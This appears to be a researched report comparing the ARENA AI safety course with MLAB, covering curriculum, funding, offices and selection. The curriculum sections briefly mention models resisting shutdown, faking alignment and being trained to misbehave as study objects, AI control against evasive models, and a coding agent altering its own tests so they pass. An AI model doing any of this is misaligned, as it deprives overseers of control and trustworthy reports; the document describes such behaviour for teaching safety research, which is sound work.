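| Feature | MLAB | ARENA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks, plus an optional fourth | Six weeks |
| Working week | Five days, with an optional sixth | Five days, roughly 9 to 5 |
| Pair programming | About eight hours a day | Most days at first, then more choice |
| TAs | Expected to know or study all the material | Could apply to teach particular chapters |
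| Projects | Optional final week | Six days within the main course |
| Access to material | On request | Free online |

O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that ARENA emphasised exercises "like MLAB", so MLAB's influence on that part of the format is documented. Pair programming and TAs probably came from MLAB too, since McDougall had very likely experienced both in Berkeley, but they are common in coding schools and he could have found them elsewhere.

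ARENA's main change was to add more time. ARENA 2.0 offered at least 240 hours of work, about twice the 120 hours of pair programming in MLAB's three compulsory weeks. ARENA said this would let participants go deeper and do more open-ended projects with supervision. ARENA also let people who knew some subjects well enough to teach them join as participants for the rest.

According to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Redwood and Lightcone planned an optional fourth week of "Capstone projects" for MLAB. ARENA kept the name and made the projects part of the main course, so that everyone would get some practice working without prepared exercises.

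ARENA also tried to supply some of the alignment discussion missing from MLAB's main curriculum. One of ARENA's three goals was to help people form their own views of different approaches to alignment, and it arranged talks and reading groups to do this. O'Rourke and McDougall admitted these were less organised than they would have liked, and thought interpretability had taken up too much of the time spent on alignment.

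ARENA was much more open with its material. In April 2023, it said only that some of the course would probably be available for self-study. By September, people could work through the exercises online, the site had received more than 2,800 unique visitors, and over 300 people had joined a Slack group for the course. Several people had asked Redwood for this kind of independent access in 2022.

MLAB's own material had also spread. By December 2023, mtrazzi had posted solutions to some of the exercises and was linking to another user's public repository, "mlab2". There is no record of whether Redwood approved that repository or had any agreement with McDougall about publishing exercises based on MLAB's.

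## How ARENA's course changed after 2023

ARENA shortened its course from six weeks to four for the third run, in January 2024, and dropped the separate chapter on training at scale. Later that year it added a week on evals, and in 2026 it added exercises on how language models come to misbehave and how researchers can study this. The first week has changed least and still looks a lot like MLAB's.

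### A shorter course, then a week on evals

Participants in ARENA 2.0 had rated the training at scale chapter poorly, and O'Rourke and McDougall planned to move its most important parts into other chapters. When ARENA advertised the third run in November 2023, it confirmed that the chapter was gone and said that GANs and VAEs, two kinds of image-generating network, would replace less essential first-week material such as array stride operations. ARENA's `as_strided` exercises also appeared in MLAB's offshoots, so this change probably removed one of the more distinctive traces of MLAB.

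ARENA also promised a better organised reading programme. For example, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted participants to discuss badly specified rewards while implementing RLHF.

ARENA replaced the final week's capstone projects with paper replications, in which participants reproduce a published result with a mentor's help. This was closer to MLAB's method, because participants can compare their answer with a known one. Capstone projects were back by the fourth run. ARENA now advertises a capstone project but still strongly encourages participants to replicate a paper, so the final week probably includes some of each.

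The fourth run, in September 2024, had an extra week on evals. ARENA said it added the week because evals had become a crucial field of AI safety and it knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. The week covers threat modelling, or working out how a model might cause harm and what a test would have to detect. Participants write multiple-choice questions, use a language model to generate more, and run the test with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build agents, programs that let a language model take a series of actions with tools. This matters because a model may be able to do something dangerous over many steps that it couldn't do in a single answer.

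Only 12 of the 33 participants filled in the feedback form for the first version of that week. On average, they rated it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness, and their most common complaint was bugs in the code. ARENA decided to put less emphasis on writing prompts by hand and more on agents and the software for running tests.

### The 2026 expansion

Soon after the seventh run ended in February 2026, ARENA completed what it called its biggest ever expansion of the material, in time for the eighth. It did this because methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months. The expansion included McDougall's alignment science chapter, David Quarel's material on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and James Hindmarch's material on AI control.

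RLVR rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem, while RLHF depends on people's preferences. AI control is the study of safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them.

The alignment science chapter has five sets of exercises, which McDougall described in *New ARENA material* (2026). Each takes one or two days.

| Exercise set | What participants do |
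|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Study small models that misbehave in many ways after training on a narrow set of bad examples |
| Science of misalignment | Examine cases where a model resisted shutdown or pretended to share its trainers' aims, and test for innocent explanations |
| Reasoning models | Regenerate parts of a model's written reasoning to find which steps change its answer |
| LLM psychology | Find and alter the internal values that go with different personas |
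| Investigator agents | Build an AI agent that talks to another model at length to bring out harmful behaviour |

Some of these exercises have less obvious answers than MLAB's did. In one, McDougall gives participants a failed steering experiment, an attempt to change a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal values, and asks them to work out what went wrong. This gives them some practice at diagnosing failures, which takes up much of real research, although McDougall has still chosen the problem for them.

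The new interpretability exercises cover three methods:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read something from a model's internal values, such as whether a statement is true. ARENA had listed probes as a topic since 2024, so these exercises expanded an existing subject.
- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's internal values.
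- An attribution graph maps how parts of a model influence one another on the way to a particular output. Participants write all the code for one themselves before they use a ready-made library, much as people on ARENA 2.0 had wanted to do with RLHF.

McDougall also changed his advice about AI coding tools. ARENA used to recommend working without GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, because writing a transformer's matrix multiplications by hand helps people understand them. McDougall now leans towards having more people use language models to get through the material faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

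He still thinks the course offers more than a research paper and a coding agent would. Someone has tested the code, the explanations come in a sensible order, and some exercises teach people to be suspicious of their results. An agent can write a decent first version of an experiment and then alter its own tests so that they pass. These are good reasons to keep the exercises, but beginners may struggle to judge which ones they can safely skip.

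### The course in autumn 2026

The table follows the outline that ARENA published for its ninth run. The last column compares it with MLAB's January 2022 timetable.

| Week | Main topics | What MLAB also had |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | PyTorch, image networks, optimisers, backpropagation, hyperparameter searches, GANs and VAEs | Everything except GANs and VAEs |
| 1 | Building GPT-2, induction heads, indirect object identification, steering, linear probes | Building GPT-2; some interpretability |
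| 2 | Basics of reinforcement learning, policy gradients, PPO, RLHF, RLVR | Policy gradients; reinforcement learning on language models |
| 3 | Building tests and agents, case studies, introduction to AI control | No equivalent |
| 4 | Capstone project | An optional project week |

Week 0 is therefore the part of the course closest to MLAB, and it still includes the renderer. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists ray tracing among the published exercises as of August 2026. Participants also still spend most days at the start of the course pair programming. ARENA now asks them to fill in a two-minute form each day, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair people who work well together.

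Alignment science doesn't have a week of its own, though its five sets would take five to ten days. ARENA fits some of this work into week 1, when participants already have to build a transformer and learn several interpretability methods. In the ninth run's outline, that week also includes model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. ARENA hadn't mentioned model organisms when it advertised the eighth run, although McDougall's emergent misalignment exercises already used them.

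### How McDougall makes an exercise

McDougall described his method in 2024. He starts with something concrete, preferably working code with results he can see. He then replicates the research until he understands it, and finally turns his own code into exercises.

He makes the replication no harder than necessary and takes code from elsewhere when he can. As he works, he writes himself explanations of anything that confuses him and divides the code into short functions. He finished most of this stage in one intense weekend for each of three ARENA exercise sets.

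When McDougall turns the result into exercises, he asks what he had to understand to write each piece of code, and tries to test one idea at a time. Anything that held him up is likely to become a hint. For example, the code he started from for superposition had a function for drawing graphs that also calculated roughly how much of a dimension each concept got. He thought this calculation was worth understanding, so he moved it out of the function and into its own exercise.

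McDougall's own confusion was useful again when he wrote about function vectors, which are patterns inside a model that represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers can extract the pattern from one run of the model and insert it into another. He first wrote this as two operations, then discovered that his software could combine them. He drew a diagram to understand the difference, included it in the course, and asked participants to make the same change to their code.

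He likes each section to end with a graph or text from a model, because that is more satisfying than passing a test. He also prefers active areas of research that teach both theory and coding without much computing power. He decided against exercises on causal tracing, an influential way of locating facts inside a model, partly because few people were still working on it.

These preferences favour interpretability, where researchers can get clear results from a small model in minutes and many publish notebooks that McDougall can build on. Material on evals is harder to write, because people may not agree on whether a test is any good.

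### Working through indirect object identification

ARENA still advertises its course with a sample exercise on indirect object identification. The example below follows the method in Nanda's TransformerLens notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*.

Suppose a participant gives GPT-2 the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". It gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The participant subtracts the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" to measure how much more likely the model makes "Mary". If the difference is 3, "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as "John".

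The participant then replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that the prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer is John. Suppose Mary's score minus John's is now −3. In a technique called activation patching, the participant runs the altered prompt again, but at one point in the model replaces the internal value, or activation, with the one saved from the normal run. The rest of the run proceeds as usual.

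| Run (invented numbers) | Mary's score minus John's | Model's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 3 | Mary, by about 20 to 1 |
| Altered prompt | −3 | John, by about 20 to 1 |
| Altered prompt with one swap | 1.5 | Mary, by about 4.5 to 1 |

To find how much of the effect the swap restored, the participant divides the improvement by the whole difference between the two prompts:

(1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

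The swap restored 75% of the effect, on a scale where 0% means it changed nothing and 100% means it fully restored the normal gap.

The two prompts differ by only one word so that swapping activations between them picks out the parts of the model that track which name is repeated. The model also has to do many other things to finish the sentence, such as recognising that a person should come next. As *How to think about activation patching* explains, most of these processes work the same way in both prompts, so swapping their activations has little effect.

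Nanda's notebook uses eight prompts, with each name in a pair as the right answer once, because GPT-2 is slightly biased towards "John" whatever the sentence says. The average gap is 3.55, and it becomes −3.55 when Nanda exchanges the prompts within each pair. He then tries a swap at each of the model's 12 layers and each of the text's 15 positions, for a total of 180 swaps. In the early layers, the important information is at the second mention of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the final word, where the model makes its prediction.

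In the invented example, the 75% shows that the swapped activation carries information that can reverse the model's answer on this prompt. The participant changed nothing else, so the swap must have caused the difference. But the result doesn't show that this part of the model worked out the answer, because that part may only have passed on what an earlier part had found. Path patching, which participants learn later in the exercise, helps trace the connections between parts.

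Swapping a different part might also restore 75% of the effect, so the percentages needn't add up to 100%, and 75% isn't this part's share of the effect. The percentage also depends on the measure. If the participant compared only the probabilities of the two names, the same swap would raise Mary's from about 5% to 82%, compared with 95% on the normal prompt, which would restore about 85% of the effect.

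A low score can also mislead. If the model needs two parts to work together, swapping one normal activation into the altered run may do nothing, because the other part is still wrong. Putting an altered activation for either part into the normal run would show that the part matters, because it would spoil the answer. If either part is enough by itself, one normal activation repairs the altered run, but one altered activation doesn't harm the normal run.

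In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Stefan Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish these two directions and recommend testing a range of altered prompts, because different prompts give different information. A single swap can therefore show a participant where to look next, but a full explanation takes much more work. The original paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, explains how GPT-2 does this one task in terms of 28 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words.

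### Whether ARENA teaches too much interpretability

ARENA reported that interpretability was the most popular part of its eighth run, with 9 of the 26 participants choosing it as their favourite, followed by reinforcement learning with 8. One participant questioned whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing, but one comment is little evidence of wider dissatisfaction.

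More people objected to the pace. Several found the interpretability week more intense than the others, and some thought they and their colleagues had completed only about half of the intended material. Others said some of the new alignment science exercises took longer than a day. Adding more topics to week 1 will probably make this worse unless ARENA makes more of them optional.

The participant still had a point, because people can enjoy a subject that won't be much use to them later. O'Rourke and McDougall had made a similar criticism of their own course in 2023. They thought interpretability suited teaching because it gives quick feedback, has many open problems and doesn't need much computing power or prior knowledge. But they suspected that so many new researchers chose it partly because courses like ARENA had so much material on it. They wanted to cover other subjects in as much depth,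 yet the third run's interpretability chapter was much larger than the second's.

By August 2026, ARENA had published 12 sets of interpretability exercises, according to Classmethod, compared with five each for reinforcement learning and evals. The taught course is more balanced, with about a week for each subject. ARENA has also begun to teach what it calls pragmatic interpretability and to put more emphasis on studying misbehaviour directly. That seems a reasonable response, since someone investigating why a model deceives people may still need to look inside it.

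Participants' feedback was also a good reason not to cut interpretability just to make room for more evals. Only one person on the eighth run chose evals as their favourite topic. Many found the evals exercises less polished and wanted quicker feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some also wanted to learn what makes an eval good, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. Several critics still said ARENA should keep the evals week.

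### The risk of speeding up AI capabilities

In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall decided that the third run would not include new chapters on evals, adversarial attacks or scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided). They wanted to work with more experts first, and they worried that good public teaching material on these subjects could help people make AI more capable.

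A reader of their report raised a related concern, that ARENA had trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". McDougall agreed that the report should have discussed this, but replied that ARENA had selected people who already knew about alignment and that every participant had chosen a project related to it. Participants' median estimate of their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety was over 70%. McDougall also said he would change his mind if a significant share of graduates were working on capabilities a year later.

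One graduate of ARENA 2.0 then said they had a good chance of taking a capabilities job within a year because money for alignment work was so scarce. The graduate preferred alignment and thought McDougall had taken sensible precautions, but believed that any course producing competent researchers would give them skills they could use on capabilities. Careful selection can't entirely prevent graduates from moving into capabilities work, since people who care about safety still need to earn a living.

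Publishing the material is a separate risk, because ARENA can't select who reads it. ARENA made its resources public because it had far more applicants than places and wanted to help the others learn. It developed the evals chapter in 2024, a year after its founder helped explain why it should wait. There is no clear public account of how ARENA resolved the earlier worry. ARENA did say that good teaching material on evals was lacking, but that shortage makes publication both more useful and potentially more harmful.

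The decision still seems defensible. Companies that build leading models already employ people who can test them and write agents, so ARENA's exercises probably make more difference to students and small safety groups. The course does carry some risk, because participants learn to improve agents' performance, and RLVR is a standard way to make models better at mathematics and programming. But these methods were widely known by the time ARENA taught them, and safety researchers need to understand them.

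### Courses that reuse the material

Other organisers have used ARENA's exercises, much as earlier ones used MLAB's. In 2023, ML4Good, which runs residential AI safety camps, asked to use parts of the material. Its camps last little more than a week, so they include only some of ARENA's coding exercises, along with discussion of AI risk and governance.

Nanda's trainees at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, also used the exercises extensively that year. Six of the 15 ranked them among their three most helpful resources. All the trainees were already learning to do interpretability research, so their rankings are better evidence about that chapter than about the rest of the course.

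ARBOx, a bootcamp in Oxford, fits some of ARENA's material into two weeks of full-time study. TARA, in Australia and New Zealand, spreads it over 14 weeks of Saturday classes. This lets people keep their jobs, but 14 Saturdays add up to less than three working weeks of class time, and participants have longer to forget things between sessions.

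## Who paid and where the courses were held

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was for years the largest grantmaker in effective altruism. It was Redwood Research's main funder when Redwood ran MLAB, and it is ARENA's only known funder. Both courses spent part of their money on bringing people from abroad to work in offices shared with AI safety researchers, MLAB in Berkeley and ARENA in London.

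### How Redwood paid for MLAB

For the first MLAB, Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure promised free housing, food and travel to Berkeley, including for people coming from other countries. Redwood Research offered the same for the second run, along with help getting visas. It also paid the TAs salaries it described as competitive. Neither run's notice offered participants a stipend.

No known grant was made specifically for MLAB. Redwood most likely paid for it out of general support, which an organisation can spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy made four grants of this kind to Redwood in 2021, totalling $9.42 million. By July 2022 Redwood had also received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to an EA Forum entry. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy granted another $10.7 million over 18 months, but Redwood had already promised to cover the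 costs of the second run.

Lightcone, which co-organised the January run, had its own general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $380,000 for Lightcone from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation. Open Philanthropy supported Lightcone in September 2022, eight months too late to fund that run. How Redwood and Lightcone split the run's costs is undocumented.

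MLAB was probably a small part of Redwood's budget. Even if each of the 28 people on the first run had cost $20,000, about twice what ARENA later spent per person, the total would have been $560,000, or 6% of Redwood's 2021 grants. Redwood also ran Constellation, the office where it held the course, so it may not have had to rent a venue. It therefore had little need to ask for separate funding, so people outside Redwood can't work out what MLAB cost.

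Open Philanthropy paid directly for what was almost certainly WMLB, one of MLAB's offshoots. It gave the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative two grants totalling $284,629 for machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The grants also supported a student research programme at Harvard and MIT, so the total doesn't show how much went to the bootcamps.

### The grants to ARENA

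ARENA's funding is much easier to follow because Open Philanthropy published each grant. The table gives the latest amounts, except for November 2023, where the records conflict.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ARENA | $18,800 | Help people interested in AI safety improve their machine learning skills |
| 2023, probably May | Conjecture | $223,569 | Support ARENA, with Conjecture as host |
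| May 2023 | AI Safety Support | $146,165 | Support ARENA |
| November 2023 | ARENA | £100,000 ($127,350) or £80,268 | Help people interested in AI safety develop machine learning expertise |
| July 2024 | ARENA | £245,895 ($318,272) | Give talented people the skills, tools and environment to move into technical alignment work |
| January 2025 | ARENA | £845,790 ($1,037,061) | Same as July 2024 |

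The $18,800 from Open Philanthropy came two months before ARENA advertised its second run. It could have covered costs left over from the first run or preparations for the second.

The second run was the first with substantial known funding. Open Philanthropy gave $223,569 to Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and $146,165 to AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people enter the field. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the charity's grant under *AI Safety Support* and dates it to May 2023, the month the course began. Conjecture's grant probably dates from the same month, because Open Philanthropy announced the two as a pair. It is unclear why Open Philanthropy split the money between two organisations.

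The November 2023 grant almost certainly paid for the third run, which ARENA advertised that month. Open Philanthropy still listed the grant as £100,000 in May 2024, but other records list it as £80,268. Open Philanthropy most likely reduced the grant later, since it also revised the amounts of the next two. The third run had only 11 participants and may have needed less money than expected.

Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists the next grant as awarded in July 2024, and Open Philanthropy updated it in August. For 2025, Open Philanthropy first announced £817,200. Good Ventures lists a higher figure, £845,790, which dates from May 2025, when the fifth run was finishing.

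Open Philanthropy classified its 2023 grants to ARENA under risks from advanced AI. From 2024, it classified later grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which aims to increase the number of people working on such risks. The newer category fits ARENA well because the course produces little research of its own.

The timing of the funding may also have affected the course. ARENA opened applications for its fourth run in July 2024, the month of the award, for a September start. It later said that it had probably lost some good participants because of the short notice. ARENA didn't attribute the short notice to funding, but an organisation that is unsure of its next grant will find it hard to advertise a course six months ahead. The 2025 grant was more than three times as large and probably made planning easier.

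There is no known grant from 2026, although ARENA thanked Coefficient Giving for its support after the eighth run that summer. The 2025 grant might have lasted that long. If it also had to cover the ninth run, it would have paid for about 140 people at roughly £6,000 each, which is less than ARENA spent per person in 2024. Coefficient Giving has therefore probably made another grant that it hasn't published. The known grants total about $1.85 million, whichever figure for November 2023 is right.

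### What each place cost

Dividing the grants by the number of participants gives a rough cost per person, assuming that each grant paid only for the runs shown in the table and that ARENA had no other money for them.

| Runs | Grants | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 2.0 | $369,734 | At least 16 | At most about $23,100 |
| ARENA 3.0 | £100,000 or £80,268 | 11 | About £9,090 or £7,300 |
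| ARENA 4.0 | £245,895 | 33 | About £7,450 ($9,640) |
| ARENA 5.0 to 7.0 | £845,790 | 84 | About £10,070 |

The figure for the fourth run is the most reliable, because Open Philanthropy made that grant two months before the run and the next one after it. The second run looks more than twice as expensive, but it lasted six weeks, had a small cohort and needed a lot of new teaching material. Some of its money may also have gone towards later work.

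The £10,070 average assumes that the 2025 grant paid for the fifth, sixth and seventh runs. A grant for roughly one year would fit, since the fifth run began three months after the award and the seventh ended about ten months later. ARENA was also taking applications for the seventh run by October 2025, with no newer grant on record, which suggests that it already had the money. The average would be about £7,690 if the grant also paid for the eighth run, or about £15,380 if it paid only for the fifth and sixth.

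The £10,070 figure is right only if ARENA also spent the whole grant on those runs and used no money left over from 2024. Even then, it is what Open Philanthropy paid, which may not be the full cost. For example, if ARENA paid less for its office than the space cost to run, someone else paid the difference.

A rise from £7,450 to £10,070 could have explanations other than waste. ARENA planned to increase its accommodation budget after complaints about the housing on the fourth run. Running courses more often may also have meant paying staff for more of the year.

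Participants bear some of the cost. ARENA seems to have paid stipends on its second run, but by the fourth it covered only travel and accommodation. No stipend amounts have turned up. Someone earning £60,000 a year who takes five weeks of unpaid leave gives up about £5,800 before tax, more than three-quarters of what Open Philanthropy spent on each place in 2024, while a student on holiday may give up very little. Dropping stipends therefore makes the course cheaper for the funder but harder to attend for people with jobs and families.

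### The argument over cost-effectiveness

ARENA's report on its fourth run didn't include the run's cost. A reader complained in the comments that this made it impossible to compare ARENA with other training programmes, and asked for at least some indication of the funding. The reader also objected to ARENA's suggestion that the course was a comparatively low-cost way for people to test whether the work suited them. To the reader, five weeks with all expenses paid seemed expensive compared with a hackathon run by Apart, an AI safety organisation.

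ARENA replied that it was confident its course was among the most cost-effective in technical AI safety, but it still didn't give a total cost. It said that it selected participants carefully and that each extra participant cost relatively little because there were no stipends. It added that four of the 33 participants had moved straight into AI safety jobs and another 24 were pursuing them. It also said that hackathons were a useful introduction to the field, while ARENA gave people weeks of training and a project.

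Another reader then found the £245,895 grant and asked whether it had paid for everything in the report. They also wondered how four people had got jobs so quickly, whether contacts at the office had helped, and what would have happened without the course. The thread contains no answer from ARENA.

ARENA's point about extra participants is relevant to decisions about cohort size, because a 34th person needs a flight and a room but not another lecturer. A funder deciding whether to support the course at all needs the average cost, which includes the staff, the TAs and the office. ARENA didn't give this figure, though it could have done so in one sentence.

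But the figure wouldn't have been enough to show whether the course was good value. Dividing the grant by the four jobs gives about £61,500 per job, which is meaningful only if ARENA was responsible for exactly those four. If three of the four people would have found their jobs anyway, the cost per job was about £246,000. If ARENA was responsible for only that one job but later helped ten other participants into jobs they wouldn't otherwise have got, it was about £22,400. The answer depends much more on what the participants would have done without ARENA than on the size of the grant. This matters in practice because all six people with confirmed AI safety jobs at the end of the eighth run had got them before it started.

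People who might dislike AI safety work can find that out at a weekend hackathon. Only two of the 33 participants became less sure that AI safety was right for them. ARENA is easier to justify as training for people who already have good reason to think they will stay in the field.

### Why the courses used shared offices

Redwood held MLAB at Constellation, a Berkeley office for people working on longtermist projects, which aim to protect humanity's long-term future. Staff from Open Philanthropy often worked there, as did researchers from the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Participants joined them for events and for lunches that Open Philanthropy indirectly paid for.

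ARENA held its second run at the Moorgate WeWork, a rented office in London that it shared with the MATS fellowship, then called SERI MATS. ARENA hoped that sharing the office would lead to useful conversations about different approaches to AI safety and show participants what the work was like in practice. Both programmes had also been hosted by Conjecture, through which Open Philanthropy had funded a London extension of MATS. This may be how they came to share the office.

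Since January 2024, ARENA has run at LISA (London Initiative for Safe AI), a shared office for AI safety organisations, researchers and training programmes. During the fourth run, in September 2024, about 80 to 100 people were working there.

Newcomers can learn things in an office like this that are hard to learn from exercises. Someone studying at home can write a working transformer without knowing which problems researchers think are important, who is hiring or what the job involves day to day. A researcher at the next desk can answer such questions in a few minutes, and may remember the person who asked when a job comes up. Seeing people do this work for a living can also make it seem a more realistic career.

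Participants' accounts suggest some of this happened. One person on the fourth run met and learned from a team at LASR, a London research programme, whose work was very similar to the participant's own research. Others mentioned meeting people from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute. On the eighth run, participants repeatedly said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. Two were in hiring processes that had come directly from their time at ARENA and LISA.

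Newcomers risk uncritically adopting the opinions of the people around them. One participant on the eighth run valued learning "what people seem to think is important", especially for studying independently later. This knowledge will help in job interviews, but it is less useful if those people are wrong. LISA houses several organisations and programmes, so participants are more likely to hear disagreement there than at a single company.

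### Ratings and crowding at LISA

ARENA asks participants to rate the value of being at LISA out of 10.

| Run | Average rating |
|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 8.9 |
| ARENA 5.0 | 9.6 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 9.7 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 9.9 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 9.4 |

The scores are very high, but none of the participants took the same course in an ordinary classroom, so they had nothing to compare LISA with. ARENA also changed the wording of the question, so small changes in the scores from run to run don't mean much. It asked people on the fourth run how valuable the environment was, and people on the eighth how far being there had contributed positively to their experience.

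The fall in LISA's rating after the seventh run probably reflects a few unhappy people. On the eighth run, 21 of the 26 participants gave LISA 10 out of 10, so the other five must have averaged about 7. Four participants complained that the office had become so crowded that it affected their concentration. People mentioned talks beside the main working area and little room to move around the desks, and one found it hard to focus at any time of day. Some also complained about delays with the entry app and a new turnstile.

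Other participants loved how busy LISA was, and ARENA attributed the disagreement to individual preference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same person may enjoy a lively lunch but struggle to debug code beside a talk. ARENA probably adds to the noise too, because more than 20 people discuss exercises in pairs. Moving talks away from the desks would keep most of the benefits of a busy office.

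Housing has been a more persistent problem. Some participants on the fourth run said that maintenance problems and long journeys to the office had affected their learning. ARENA promised to spend more on housing and book it earlier. For the eighth run, it used ARK Canary Wharf. Participants liked the gym, pool and study space there, but had no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves.

The journey to LISA still took 40 minutes each way, or about 33 hours over a five-week course. Several participants also thought that living closer would have helped the cohort get to know one another. ARENA said that demand for group accommodation pushes up London prices in summer. But it said it would give more weight to distance in future and treat air conditioning as essential for summer courses.

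## How participants were recruited and selected

Redwood Research and ARENA chose participants in much the same way, with an application form, an online test and then a conversation with a member of staff. In 2022 Redwood openly preferred people who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism. ARENA mainly considers how likely applicants are to work on AI safety instead of general AI development, and how good they are at the technical work, especially programming.

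### Where the courses advertised

Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure posted *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* on the EA Forum on 3 November 2021, and also on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment. Applicants had only 12 days, but some people had already filled in an interest form, and Redwood and Lightcone told one of them that there was no need to apply again. It is unclear where they had advertised that form. They also encouraged people who couldn't come in January to apply for possible later cohorts.

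Redwood recruited through both forums again in 2022, when Shlegeris posted *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* on the Alignment Forum. Redwood invited people it had turned down for the first run to apply again.

ARENA has advertised on LessWrong and, at least until the seventh run, on the EA Forum. It labelled its EA Forum post for the fifth run a duplicate of the LessWrong one, which suggests that by then it announced runs mainly on LessWrong. For the sixth run, held from 1 September to 3 October 2025, ARENA also used AI safety Slack groups, its own mailing list and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism.

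Effective altruism's main website listed ARENA's seventh and eighth runs among its opportunities. The 2026 listing had a note saying that AI generated its text, so the website's editors probably added the listing. It shows that they thought the course would interest their readers, but it doesn't show that ARENA sought applicants there.

ARENA deliberately recruits through channels it describes as "relatively narrow" because it mainly wants applicants who already know something about AI safety. Graduates could also use their skills to make AI more powerful, so ARENA has to judge applicants' intentions, which is easier when most applicants are sincere.

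As an example with invented numbers, suppose the form and interview pass 90% of applicants who sincerely intend to work on safety and 10% of those who don't. If 80 out of 100 applicants are sincere, 72 of them pass along with 2 of the others, so about 97% of those who pass are sincere. If a general advertisement attracts a pool in which only 20 out of 100 are sincere, 18 of them pass along with 8 of the others, and the proportion falls to about 69%. This is a reason ARENA might not want many applications from ordinary job sites.

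The drawback is that good programmers who would care about AI safety if they knew more about it may never hear of the course. ARENA seems to accept this, since it says it isn't a true entry-level programme.

### What ARENA asked on the form

In 2023, ARENA expected the application form to take about 20 minutes. It asked applicants about their career goals and what would help them most, and O'Rourke and McDougall later used the common answers to write questions for the exit survey. By the fifth run, in 2025, ARENA expected the form to take much longer, estimating under an hour in one place and up to an hour and a half in another.

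One unsuccessful applicant complained that the published criteria required little knowledge of AI safety, but that applicants had to explain on the form how a research agenda in the field could fail and interpret a technical paper. The applicant had spent about 30 minutes on the rest of the form and thought decent answers to those two questions would take more than 90 minutes of extra research.

ARENA replied that it wanted evidence of "substantial engagement" with AI safety research but didn't expect perfect answers. It said regular readers of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum shouldn't need hours of research to answer the questions. The time limit was an estimate, and applicants could take as long as they liked.

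ARENA's published criteria ask for people who "care about AI safety", but someone can care about it without having read enough to criticise a research agenda. The questions therefore favour people who already spend time on those forums. They do have an advantage over asking about motives, because anyone can claim to care and a specific criticism takes some knowledge.

Conscientious applicants may also spend far longer than ARENA intends. The last question on the seventh run's form was about a paper on anti-scheming, which means stopping AI models from secretly pursuing their own aims. One applicant reported in a comment on ARENA's call that they finished the other questions in 10 minutes, then spent 160 minutes on this one, including an attempt at a follow-up experiment. An applicant for the sixth run posted a log whose last entries were asking family for feedback at 2:48 a.m. and submitting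 the form at 2:50. Long forms could put off people with children or demanding jobs, though ARENA hasn't published how many people start the form without finishing it.

### The coding test and interview

Applicants who get past the form take a coding test, which ARENA calls "Leetcode-style" after a website of short programming puzzles that many people use to prepare for job interviews. A test like this can show whether someone writes correct code quickly, which matters on a course where people program most of the day, but it is less useful for judging research ability.

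The last step is an online interview. In 2023, ARENA said the interview would cover applicants' backgrounds and their interests in "AI safety & this course". Since 2025 it has mentioned only their backgrounds and interest in the course. By then ARENA had added harder questions about AI safety to the form, so it probably still cared about the subject, and interviewers may well still ask about it.

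ARENA left some details of its selection process out of its report on the fourth run, saying that publishing them might cause problems in future rounds. This is reasonable, because applicants could tailor their answers to a known marking scheme. But it means outsiders can't tell how much weight ARENA gives each criterion, or whether it would admit an excellent programmer who gave a weak answer on AI safety.

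The admission standard also depends on the number of places. For the third run, ARENA planned to take 10 to 15 people in London and 20 to 40 online. Both groups would take the same tests, but ARENA expected to set a higher standard for London because it had fewer places there.

ARENA now takes longer to decide on applications and gives participants more notice. In 2023 it promised to reply by 7 May for a course starting on 22 May. The fourth run's interviews ended less than four weeks before the course began, and ARENA accepted several late applications. For the eighth run, applications closed on 8 March 2026, the coding test ran from 19 March to 5 April, and ARENA announced its decisions on 15 April. This gave participants nearly six weeks to prepare, about as long as Redwood and Lightcone had planned to give people before the first MLAB.

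### Applications, offers and attendance

Redwood didn't publish application numbers for either MLAB, and none are available for ARENA's first three runs. The percentages below are rounded because most of ARENA's application figures are approximate.

| Run | Applications | Offers | Attended | Offers as a share of applications | Attendance as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | About 350 | 33 | 33 | 9% | 9% |
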